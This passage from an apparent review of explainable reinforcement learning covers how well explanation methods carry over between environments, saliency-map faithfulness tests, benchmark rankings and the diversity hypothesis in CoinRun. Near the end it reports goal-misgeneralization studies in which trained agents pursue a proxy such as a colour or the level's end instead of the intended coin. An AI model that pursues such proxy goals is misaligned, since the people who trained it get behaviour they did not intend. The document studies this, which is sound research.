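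One way to judge whether a result carries over from one setting to another is to draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) treats the general task as deciding, for any such diagram, whether what the settings share outweighs their differences. If every mechanism is marked, no information can pass from one setting to the other. For Pac-Man and a warehouse, almost every mechanism would be marked, since the network, the inputs, the people and the task all differ. A researcher who still expects the explanation method to work has to name something that stays the same, such as people's ability to follow a short list of rules.

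Cartwright thinks even this approach assumes too much. The diagrams work if each cause keeps making the same contribution when the others change, as gravity keeps pulling a pin down while a magnet lifts it. She calls this a tendency, and argues that a result from one place can support a prediction about another mainly by giving evidence of a tendency. But causes often work only in combination, and the usual experiments don't show which ones contribute steadily. If saliency maps help people only when the game is familiar and the agent plays well, they may make no steady contribution that would carry over to other environments.

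#### Could something in the target defeat it?

Even a cause that works reliably can be outweighed by others. After trials in Tennessee showed that smaller classes improved reading scores, California cut class sizes almost in half statewide within about a year, but scores hardly improved. According to Cartwright's widely accepted account, the small classes did help, but California suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and the quality of both fell. Likewise, explanations might help each supervisor understand the robot but take so long to read that the supervisor misses other alarms.

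Rachum and colleagues also predict that at least one method in their benchmark will make the language model worse at repairing some fault than having no method. They expect this when a method's output is a confident report of something that is true of the agent but did not cause the fault, which directs attention to the wrong place.

One could object that this premise is impossible to establish, because nobody can check everything that might go wrong. Shadish and colleagues answer a similar objection about rival explanations for experimental results by asking researchers to rule out only the plausible ones. They also warn that an explanation that seems implausible can turn out to be right. Few scientists took seriously the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, because they assumed that nothing could live in so much acid. After Marshall and Warren found bacteria in patients' stomachs in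 1982, the idea became plausible, and it later proved correct for most ulcers.

Some of the conditions that make an explanation method fail may arise only after people start using it. Steel cites an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. Both landowners and labourers benefited at first, but the landowners then found that with two crops, renting harvesting machines was better than hiring people, and the labourers lost wages. Similarly, a supervisor who learns to rely on the robot's display may stop walking the aisles, and so lose the chance to notice when the display is wrong. A short study would not detect this, because the participants would not have had time to change their habits.

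### How wide the uncertainty is

We can learn little about how well an explanation method will work in one environment by testing it in another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people who see its explanations predict the agent's moves in one game 15 percentage points more accurately than people who don't. The standard error (the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people) is 4 points. The 95% range for the true gain in that game is 15 ± 1.96 × 4, or about 7 to 23 points, so the method very probably helps there.

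Now suppose that the true gain varies between environments with a standard deviation of 12 points. The game in the study may have suited the method unusually well or unusually badly, and so may the next environment. Both variations add to the uncertainty from the limited number of people:

√(4² + 12² + 12²) ≈ 17.4, and 1.96 × 17.4 ≈ 34

The 95% range for the gain in a new environment is therefore 15 ± 34, or from −19 to 49 points. The explanations would have roughly a one in five chance of making people's predictions worse. Recruiting ten times as many participants would cut the standard error from 4 to 1.3 but narrow the range only from ±34 to ±33, because the extra participants would all watch the same game and so provide no information about how the gain varies between games.

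This calculation assumes the figure of 12, but a researcher with one environment cannot estimate it. Seeing any variation requires at least two results, and two give a very poor estimate. In *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) describe how to calculate such a range when the variation has to be estimated from the studies themselves. They replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier when there are few studies. The table applies their approach to the invented example, with as many participants in each environment as in the first. The right-hand column assumes that the estimate is exactly 12.

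| Environments tested | Range if the 12 is known | Range if the 12 is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±34 | Impossible to calculate |
| 2 | ±29 | ±190 |
| 5 | ±26 | ±37 |
| 10 | ±25 | ±29 |

The ranges never shrink to zero, because environments differ. But a researcher who can recruit ten times as many participants learns much more about a new environment by spreading them over ten games than by testing them all in one.

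No one has measured this variation for explanation methods in general, so 12 may be far too high or too low. The variation is often large in medicine, where there is better data. IntHout and colleagues examined 479 combined analyses of medical trials that had a significant average effect and some variation between trials. In 72% of them, the 95% range for the effect in a new setting included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. For example, seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps showed a clear average benefit, but the estimated chance of the treatment either not helping or doing harm in a new setting was about 15%.

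Many studies simply report whether a method succeeded, and a second calculation covers these. If a method fails in a share *p* of environments, the chance that it succeeds in *n* environments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives a 5 per cent chance of such a run is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
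| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

After one success, an explanation method might still fail in 19 out of 20 environments. After ten successes and no failures, which would be an unusually strong record in this field, it might still fail in about a quarter of environments.

These figures hold only if the researcher drew the environments at random from the set that the claim covers, which researchers almost never do. Nobody has a list of all the environments in which people might want to explain an agent, and developers start with ones that suit their method. Results from ten Atari games apply at most to Atari games. Shadish and colleagues found the same difficulty in social research, where random samples of settings are even rarer than random samples of people, partly because many schools or hospitals refuse to take part. They suggest deliberately choosing varied cases instead,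 but no statistical theory justifies deriving a figure such as 26 per cent from cases chosen that way. The range of ±34 has a similar weakness, since it applies only to new environments that resemble those already tested.

### Why one failure can count for more than ten successes

One failure can disprove the claim that an explanation method works for every learned agent, but no number of successes can prove it. Karl Popper made this point about the claim that all swans are white, which a single black swan disproves. Someone who claims that a method explains any agent trained by reinforcement learning should therefore welcome a test in an environment where the method seems likely to fail.

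A narrower claim is harder to refute. If a developer claims only that an explanation method works when an agent has a few named inputs, then neither success nor failure in Pac-Man, where the agent sees pixels, is evidence for or against that claim.

Even a relevant failure may have several causes. Shadish and colleagues cite the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a test refutes a claim only if the claim is fully specified and the measure is valid, and that no one can be sure of either. A saliency map may show nothing of interest because the method is poor, it was set up badly, or the agent learned so little that there is nothing to explain, as with the Ms. Pac-Man agent that always chose the same action. Shadish and colleagues still think attempts to refute a claim are worthwhile, since the corrections that follow are usually small.

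A developer who narrows a claim after each failure can keep it from ever being proved wrong. After a failure in Pac-Man, the developer might limit the claim to named inputs, and after a failure with patient records, to named inputs without gaps. The narrower claim may well be true, but the failure that prompted it can't also serve as its test, so the developer needs an environment that played no part in the correction.

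A single success can show that something is possible. If one supervisor finds a real fault using a decision tree, then trees can help someone find a fault. Shadish and colleagues defend experiments that aim only to show that an effect can occur, even under conditions so special that the effect has little practical use.

A failure under easy conditions can also save a lot of work. The language model in the planned benchmark receives the agent's code and network, and can retrain the agent. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help the model even with this access is unlikely to help someone who can only watch the agent. They propose using the benchmark as a filter, at least until they have compared its results with those of human readers.

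The same reasoning is riskier across environments, because it assumes the test is easier in every respect that affects the method. A method that relies on named inputs could fail on Pac-Man's pixels and still work with patient records.

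## Whether an explanation matches the agent, and how simulators make this testable

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by changing what it marks as important and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common form, in which researchers remove the features or moments marked as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity, while removing the parts marked as unimportant should make little difference.

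### How a saliency map is computed

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a saliency method that many later studies use or criticise. The method applies the patch-by-patch blurring described earlier at every fifth pixel across and down. For each patch, it measures how much the blurring changes the network's raw scores for the possible actions, before the network turns them into probabilities.

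The altered frame *I*′, blurred around a point (*i*, *j*), is a mixture of the original frame *I* and a blurred copy *A*:

*I*′ = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*(*i*, *j*)) + *A* ⊙ *M*(*i*, *j*)

The mask *M* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, highest at the chosen point and fading with distance, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If π<sub>u</sub> stands for the list of raw action scores, the saliency of the point is:

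*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π<sub>u</sub>(*I*) − π<sub>u</sub>(*I*′)‖²

A region's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores when that region is blurred. Suppose the robot's network gives scores of 2 to up, 1 to right, and 0 to left and down. Blurring the staircase changes the first two scores to 1.5 each, so its saliency is ½ × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25, and the robot becomes as likely to go right as up. Blurring the charger lowers all four scores by 1, so its saliency is ½ × 4 = 2. The charger is eight times as salient as the staircase, but blurring it doesn't affect the robot's choice, because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

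Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a plain grey square adds new edges and colour to the picture, whereas a blur mostly makes the location of objects less certain. But a Breakout agent encounters only sharp-edged balls in training, so training does not shape the network's response to a blurred one. The change in output may therefore come partly from the unfamiliarity of the blurred picture.

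Greydanus and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of each frame, encoding the move that an expert agent would probably make, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hints. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly separated them in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents that received real hints. This shows that the method can find a strong cue in a fixed place, but there was no known answer against which to check its maps of the agents' ordinary strategies.

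### Testing the stories people tell about saliency maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, 40 of which gave a reason for the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 had any further experimental support. For one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

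Some of the other claims are hard to test. One was that an agent playing the game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results.

They also separate three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What it changes | Example with the robot |
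|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Blurring the staircase on the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | The state of the world, but not the concept under test | Mirroring the whole floor plan |
| Fat-hand | The state and, unintentionally, the concept as well | Moving the robot away from the stairs to test how it reacts to stairs |

Saliency methods mostly distort pixels, but the claims based on them are about objects in the game, such as balls, tunnels and enemies. To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which the experimenter can place every object. They trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, and tested one hypothesis about Breakout and two about Amidar.

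In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps highlight it, so people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and found that whatever the agent had learned was tied to a location. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Reflecting the bricks did not preserve the pattern either, even when they reflected the ball and paddle too.

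In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the agent used the score to guide its route. They reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by varying amounts depending on the change, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For a method that hides whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The main text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, whereas the appendix lists *p*-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The discrepancy matters little, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

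The saliency maps correctly suggested that the agent was using the score, since changing the score harmed its play. But how brightly the maps highlighted the score did not usefully predict how much harm a particular change would do.

The last hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. With the object-hiding method, moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, and the correlations for the five enemies lay between −0.063 and 0.039. With the blurring method, nearer enemies were slightly more salient in recorded play, with correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3 between distance and saliency. Someone who had only these recordings might have accepted the hypothesis, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, they detected the link for only one of the five.

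Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need testing by other means. Two games are enough to refute the idea that a natural reading of a saliency map is reliably correct, but not to estimate how often such readings fail, because the researchers picked popular or striking hypotheses and tested agents trained with a single algorithm. Both games are deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can do well in such a game by memorising what to do at particular places, which may be why the tunnel mattered in only one position. An agent trained on random layouts might have learned something closer to what people assumed.

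A later study shows saliency maps passing a test of this kind. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency that fell on each object in Breakout, using ten agents for each of four algorithms. Agents trained with two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, ended up with about 60 per cent of it on the bricks. For A2C and PPO agents the share was about 20 per cent. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks:

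change in reward = (reward with new colour − normal reward) / normal reward

This came close to −1, an almost complete collapse, for the DQN and QR-DQN agents and stayed near 0 for the others. Recolouring the score display or the wall affected none of them. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. In a version of Pong with two balls, Beylier and colleagues found that agents mostly went for the ball with higher saliency, even after the balls swapped colours.

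This claim was more modest than the one about tunnels. Whether an agent depends on the bricks is close to what a saliency map measures, but saying that it aims at tunnels attributes a plan to it, which no saliency map shows. The algorithm may also matter. Atrey and colleagues tested the tunnel claim on an A2C agent, the kind that paid little attention to bricks in the later study, and the result might have been different with a DQN agent.

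### Whether the best method stays the best

Studies that run the same explanation methods in several environments give the most direct evidence on whether results carry over. They can test, for example, whether the most faithful method in Pac-Man is also the most faithful in Breakout.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on four Atari games, with one DQN agent per game:

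- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method described above.
- Occlusion covers square patches with a single colour.
- RISE hides many random parts of the frame and averages the results.
- LIME hides whole segments of the picture and fits a simple model to the agent's responses. The researchers tried three ways of cutting the picture into segments.
- SARFA counts only changes specific to the action that the agent chose.

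They first tested whether the maps depend on what the agent has learned by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and comparing the maps. A faithful map should change a great deal. Randomizing the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the agent's decision, changed Noise Sensitivity's maps only a little. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them did not help, but measuring the change in the chosen action alone, instead of adding up the changes in all the actions, did. As in the example of the robot's charger, the sum can be large even when the decision hasn't changed.

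For the main comparison, the researchers filled the entire frame with black or with random pixels, then restored the original pixels 84 at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. A map scored better the sooner the agent's output recovered. They scored recovery separately for two outputs, the estimated value of the situation and the advantage of the chosen action over the alternatives. The table lists the method with the highest average score over 1,000 frames of each game.

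| Output and fill | Pac-Man | Frostbite | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, random fill | RISE | RISE | RISE | LIME |
| Advantage, random fill | RISE | Random map | Random map | RISE |
| Value, black fill | Occlusion | Occlusion | LIME | LIME |
| Advantage, black fill | SARFA | SARFA | SARFA | LIME |

Within a row, the same method often wins in three games and a different one wins in Breakout. The quality of play doesn't explain this, because the agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well and the other two games badly. With only one agent per game, the cause could be something about Breakout or about the agent that played it. In two cells, a map of random numbers beat every real method.

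The choice of fill affected the scores more than the choice of game did. When Huber and colleagues switched Occlusion from black patches to grey ones, its value score with random fill in Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98, well above the 1.1 of RISE, which had previously scored highest. With black fill, the same switch lowered Occlusion's score to roughly that of a random map.

The second large comparison, *XRL-Bench*, covers six game environments. In four of them the agent receives a list of numbers: cart-pole has 4, Lunar Lander 8, Flappy Bird 12, and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial online basketball game, 520. In Breakout and Pong the agent receives images. The benchmark has four measures of fidelity and one of stability:

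| Measure | What the researcher does | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Replaces the most important inputs with zeros and checks how often the agent's action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Does this to the least important inputs | High |
| PGI | Adds a little random noise to the most important inputs and measures the change in output | High |
| PGU | Does this to the least important inputs | Low |
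| RIS | Changes the input slightly and measures how much the explanation changes | Low |

Here are the rankings of seven methods in the four environments with numerical inputs. The first number in each cell is the rank on AIM and the second is the rank on PGI.

| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart-pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 6 | 1, 2 |
| DeepSHAP | 5, 6 | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
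| GradientSHAP | 4, 7 | 3=, 3 | 3, 1 | 7, 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 5 | 3=, 4 | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| SARFA | 6, 2 | 7, 6 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 |
| Perturbation saliency | 7, 3 | 6, 7 | 5, 7 | 4, 7 |
| TabularLIME | 2, 1 | 5, 1 | 7, 4 | 3, 3 |

TabularSHAP ranks first on AIM in all of these games. The benchmark's developers also designed this method and use it in commercial games. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent, then divides the credit for each decision among the trees' inputs. The ranking of the other methods varies by game. TabularLIME, for example, is second in Dunk City and last in cart-pole.

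When explanation methods are ranked by PGI, their order in the three small games is a poor guide to their order in the large one, Dunk City. Rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, is 0.36 to 0.64 between pairs of small games, but −0.14 to −0.64 between Dunk City and each small game. SARFA and perturbation saliency rank below all three gradient-based methods (DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients) in every small game, but above all three in Dunk City. With only seven methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so none of these correlations is strong evidence by itself. Still, these results give no reason to think a developer could choose a method for Dunk City by testing it on cart-pole.

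The methods' rankings are no more consistent across the two image games, Breakout and Pong. DeepSHAP has the best AIM score in both, but integrated gradients ranks first of five on PGI in Breakout and last in Pong. SARFA ranks second of seven on stability in Dunk City and last in Lunar Lander.

Some of this variation may come from the measures. In cart-pole, zeros describe a motionless cart in the centre of the track with its pole upright. Replacing an input with zero therefore signals that nothing needs correcting, rather than removing information. In another game, zero may be a value that the agent never sees.

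Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same sensitivity in image classifiers, where the ranking of more than 15 methods depended heavily on the fill. They proved that it arises even in the simplest models. For example, a model might multiply its first input by 3 and its second by 1, then add the results. If the inputs are 1 and 6, the output is 3 + 6 = 9. Replacing the first input with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing the second lowers it by 6, so the second looks more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 raises the output by an average of 1.5 when added to the first input and 0.5 when added to the second, so the first looks more important. A method that ranks inputs by weight times value therefore scores best on the zero test, and one that ranks them by weight alone scores best on the noise test. Both methods describe the model correctly,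 but the first measures how much each input contributes to the output, and the second measures how much the output changes when an input changes.

They also found a trade-off, because fills that remove more information tend to produce stranger pictures. Tests that start from a fully covered image and uncover it, like those of Huber and colleagues, gave more stable rankings, but 80 per cent of the score came from pictures far from anything in the training data.

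Newer comparisons cover other kinds of agent. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies three attribution methods to a learned vehicle-routing system and measures fidelity by how often disturbing the top-ranked location changes the decision. Averaged over six versions of the system, the methods' scores are within 0.02 of each other. Yet the methods highlight different kinds of information, so users shown different methods could understand the system differently, and their fidelity scores would not be grounds for preferring one.

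*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) compares decision trees with two kinds of regression as surrogate policies in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Trees generally played best in Ms. Pac-Man, but a logistic regression did better for the DQN agent. How often a surrogate matched its agent's actions was a poor guide to how well it played. One regression matched 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly, while a tree that matched only 54.7 per cent of the time played very well, presumably because a few decisions matter far more than the rest.

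Rachum and colleagues are planning a repair benchmark that would compare explanation methods in a small grid world, data-centre cooling and traffic-light control. It could show whether the methods rank the same in a simplified industrial task as in a toy one, but it would measure how useful the explanations are for repair, not how faithful they are to the agent.

### How much control the checks need

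The tests so far need different degrees of control over the environment. *XRL-Bench* uses saved observations. The researcher alters the numbers, feeds them to the network and records its response, without restarting the game. Atrey and colleagues needed to be able to place bricks and enemies anywhere in the game, so that it would draw the new situation correctly.

The most demanding tests replay whole runs. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied a learned robot policy that works from two cameras, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction. They divided a successful run into stages, replaced one or more inputs during some stages (for example, a camera image with an average image), and reran the task from the same starting point. An input counted as important if the robot failed without it. Over 30 simulated tasks, this method identified the information the robot needed more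 faithfully than measuring the immediate change in its action did.

A changed action often does no lasting harm, because the robot can correct itself later. Kim and Park even found cases in which the arm never returned to its original path but still completed the task. A map based on the immediate change in action would mark the input behind that change as important, although the robot could complete the task without it.

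This method requires many runs. With four inputs and, say, four stages, there are 16 pieces to replace. Kim and Park removed and restored the pieces in 128 random orders, which for a task of this size means about 2,000 runs, each from the same starting position. A simulator can do this overnight. On a real robot, someone would have to put every object back in place about 2,000 times.

*STACHE* (2025) presents a method for small environments whose states consist of a few separate facts, each with a limited number of values. The method searches the neighbouring states exactly and checks which action the policy would take in each, so the explanation matches the policy completely. It would suit the robot's grid well, but it would not be feasible for camera images because they have far too many neighbouring states to search.

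Another way to remove the guesswork is to explain a system whose workings are fully known, such as the console in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon. The obvious gradient calculation, which measures how the screen responds to a tiny change in the joystick signal, gives exactly zero because the cannon moves in whole steps, which a gradient can't register. Anyone who trusted this result would conclude that the joystick does nothing. The example exposes a weakness in a method for explaining the console, but no one has yet used the console to check explanations of a learned agent.

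### When nobody can reset the world

Suppose the robot now works in a real building, and an engineer wants to know whether it avoids stairs or yellow tape. The engineer can use several substitutes for resetting the world, but each has a weakness.

The easiest option is to use recorded data. The engineer can search the robot's logs for staircases without tape and see what it did, but the logs may not contain any. Atrey and colleagues suggest that recordings can still rule out some hypotheses early, since a cause nearly always produces some correlation. An exception is a heating agent that responds to room temperature so well that the room stays at 20 degrees. In its logs, heating and room temperature will be uncorrelated. A correlation in the recordings can also largely disappear once someone intervenes, as happened with the Amidar enemies.

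The engineer could also test the claim about tape directly by painting the tape out of a saved camera image and feeding the result to the network. Atrey and colleagues note that they could have moved the Breakout tunnel this way, without access to the game's internal state. Photographs are harder to edit because the tape may leave a shadow or a reflection, and if the robot combines several frames or sensors, the engineer has to edit all of them consistently. Picard and colleagues found that even software that fills gaps with plausible content doesn't solve the problem of unnatural images. An edited image also can't show whether a robot that hesitates at an untaped staircase would have gone down it.

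A simulator of the building would show what happens next. Engineers can build one by hand, but if they don't think to include the tape, they can't test its effect. Alternatively, they can train a model on the robot's logs to predict what the cameras will record after each action. But the logs contain no stairs without tape, so the model's predictions of how those stairs look and how the robot would move on them are guesses, and these are the predictions the engineers need to be right. Checking that the simulator reproduces past runs doesn't test them, because none of those runs included an untaped staircase.

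The remaining option is to run trials in the building itself. The engineer can put a barrier across one staircase, remove its tape and send the robot past. This is the only substitute in which the robot, the stairs and the consequences are all real, but safety and cost limit what anyone can try. The robot may also react to the barrier, which would make this a fat-hand intervention. Trials are also few, so they can miss a rare effect. If removing the tape changes the robot's route in one run out of 20, 20 trial runs have a 36 per cent chance of showing no change. In a hospital, a comparable trial might mean withholding information from a system that is helping to treat someone, and there may be no safe way to do that.

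## How the variety of an environment affects what can be explained

Simple environments tend to have little variety, which can make an agent harder to explain even though there are fewer objects and rules to mention. Several explanations may fit the agent's behaviour equally well, and an agent that can succeed by memorising may contain little that a person would recognise.

Suppose an agent learns to fetch keys from mazes, and every key in its training is both red and square. The rules "it seeks red" and "it seeks squares" predict the same route in every training maze. If each rule predicts the agent's choice correctly 95 per cent of the time, an observer who starts out thinking the rules equally likely will still think so after a thousand of these mazes. A maze that contains a round red key and a square blue one separates the two rules. If the agent goes to the round red key, the odds in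 favour of colour become 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1.

### Colour, shape or something else

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way to it. An observer would naturally conclude that the agent seeks yellow.

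Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this conclusion was too simple. They built a smaller maze, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. They also removed an easily missed difference between the objects: shrinking the image for the agent had erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead.

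The agents receive colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has a high value in both the red and the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents learned to find the line using a particular grid. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see a green line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. The choice of grid was arbitrary and could change if the same training were repeated from a different random start. This account is incomplete, because an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

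In a newer maze experiment, shape tended to matter more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Most agents were trained in two stages with different goals, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. Explaining such an agent by its latest goal would miss part of what drives it. All three studies used small mazes, pixel images and the same learning algorithm, yet the cue that mattered most in one did not reliably matter most in another.

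### Reading a CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids buzzsaws, enemies and lava, and collects a coin at the right-hand end. A program builds each level at random from a set of rules, a method called procedural generation. Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that failed about one level in 200, and built an interface to show what its network responds to. The interface explains the network's value estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the chance of reaching the coin.

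For each game image *x*, the network's middle layer produces a list of numbers, *A*(*x*), from which the later layers calculate the value, *F*(*A*(*x*)). The interface uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each number adds to or subtracts from the value:

attribution = *A*(*x*) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A*(*x*)) dα

This method raises all the numbers together from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect along the way. The attributions sum to *F*(*A*(*x*)) − *F*(0), the whole difference from a blank layer. The interface then groups numbers that tend to contribute together into a few features and shows real game images in which each feature is most active. People could recognise many of these features as objects, such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

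To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues changed the network's weights so that the later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
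| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws and left its other abilities almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the feature's label was faithful, since a wrong label probably would not have predicted such a specific failure. But the label was also incomplete, because making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than removing the feature did. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

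### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only when they trained the agent on many game levels, and mostly in the layer that picks out objects. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis: a network will usually develop features that people can interpret at a particular level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do.

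Under the "only if" part, a network trained without enough variety can succeed by memorising, so it doesn't need to learn features general enough for people to recognise. Hilton and colleagues don't expect the "if" part to hold strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has few visual patterns and a few simple rules of movement. Consistent with the hypothesis, the network's features for objects were readable, while its lower-level features seemed to be memorised combinations of colours and its higher-level features were mixtures that were hard to decipher.

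To test the hypothesis, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks with each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight features were interpretable. For each number of levels, the table shows the average and range of the four judgements, and the share of new levels that the two networks completed.

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Range | New levels completed |
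|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4–53% | 62–64% |
| 300 | 13% | 6–23% | 67–68% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10–21% | 73–75% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24–45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54–90% | 97–98% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75–90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70–96% | 99% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its own training levels, so a researcher who tested only on those would not have noticed that some agents had memorised them. Interpretability and success on new levels both rose overall as the number of training levels increased, but between 100 and 1,000 levels, the agents got better at new levels while their features became no easier to interpret.

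The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Hilton and colleagues point out. The two raters sometimes disagreed widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 53 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 9 per cent. Nobody told them how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess, because a memorising network's value estimate rises smoothly towards the end of a level. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

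The definition of "interpretable" may also have favoured the hypothesis. The raters judged whether a feature kept to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense, and they marked down features that focused on the background. But a network that has memorised a level may really use the background to track progress through the level. A feature that does this could be faithful and easy to describe, yet be rated uninterpretable because a person wouldn't use it, so the ratings partly measure how plausible a feature seems to people.

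Gradient-based feature visualisation also failed on CoinRun, although it works well elsewhere. The method starts with random noise and adjusts the image until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. This produces recognisable patterns with networks trained to classify photographs, but with the CoinRun network it produced clouds of colour in every layer except the first. Hilton and colleagues tried jittering the image, penalising extreme colours, adding noise in training, and training on randomly generated artwork, but none of this helped. They suspect that the game requires so little vision that the network can rely on small configurations of pixels, which works on game images but makes the network respond unpredictably to artificial ones. A developer who tested the method only on CoinRun would therefore underestimate it.

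### An agent that did not seek the coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues recognised that this makes attributions ambiguous. If the value should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total on every ordinary level.

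Langosco and colleagues separated these cues by training an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then moving the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An attribution map of its value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but could not show whether the coin also mattered. Comparing images with and without a coin showed that the coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate.

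The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The part of the network that estimates value and the part that chooses actions had learned different things, and neither had learned to seek the coin. A faithful explanation of the value estimate can therefore mislead readers about what the agent does.

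This shows that finding a coin feature isn't enough to conclude that an agent seeks coins. It doesn't show that Hilton and colleagues mislabelled their features, because they used a different network and a slightly different version of the game, and had confirmed the buzzsaw label by removing the feature.

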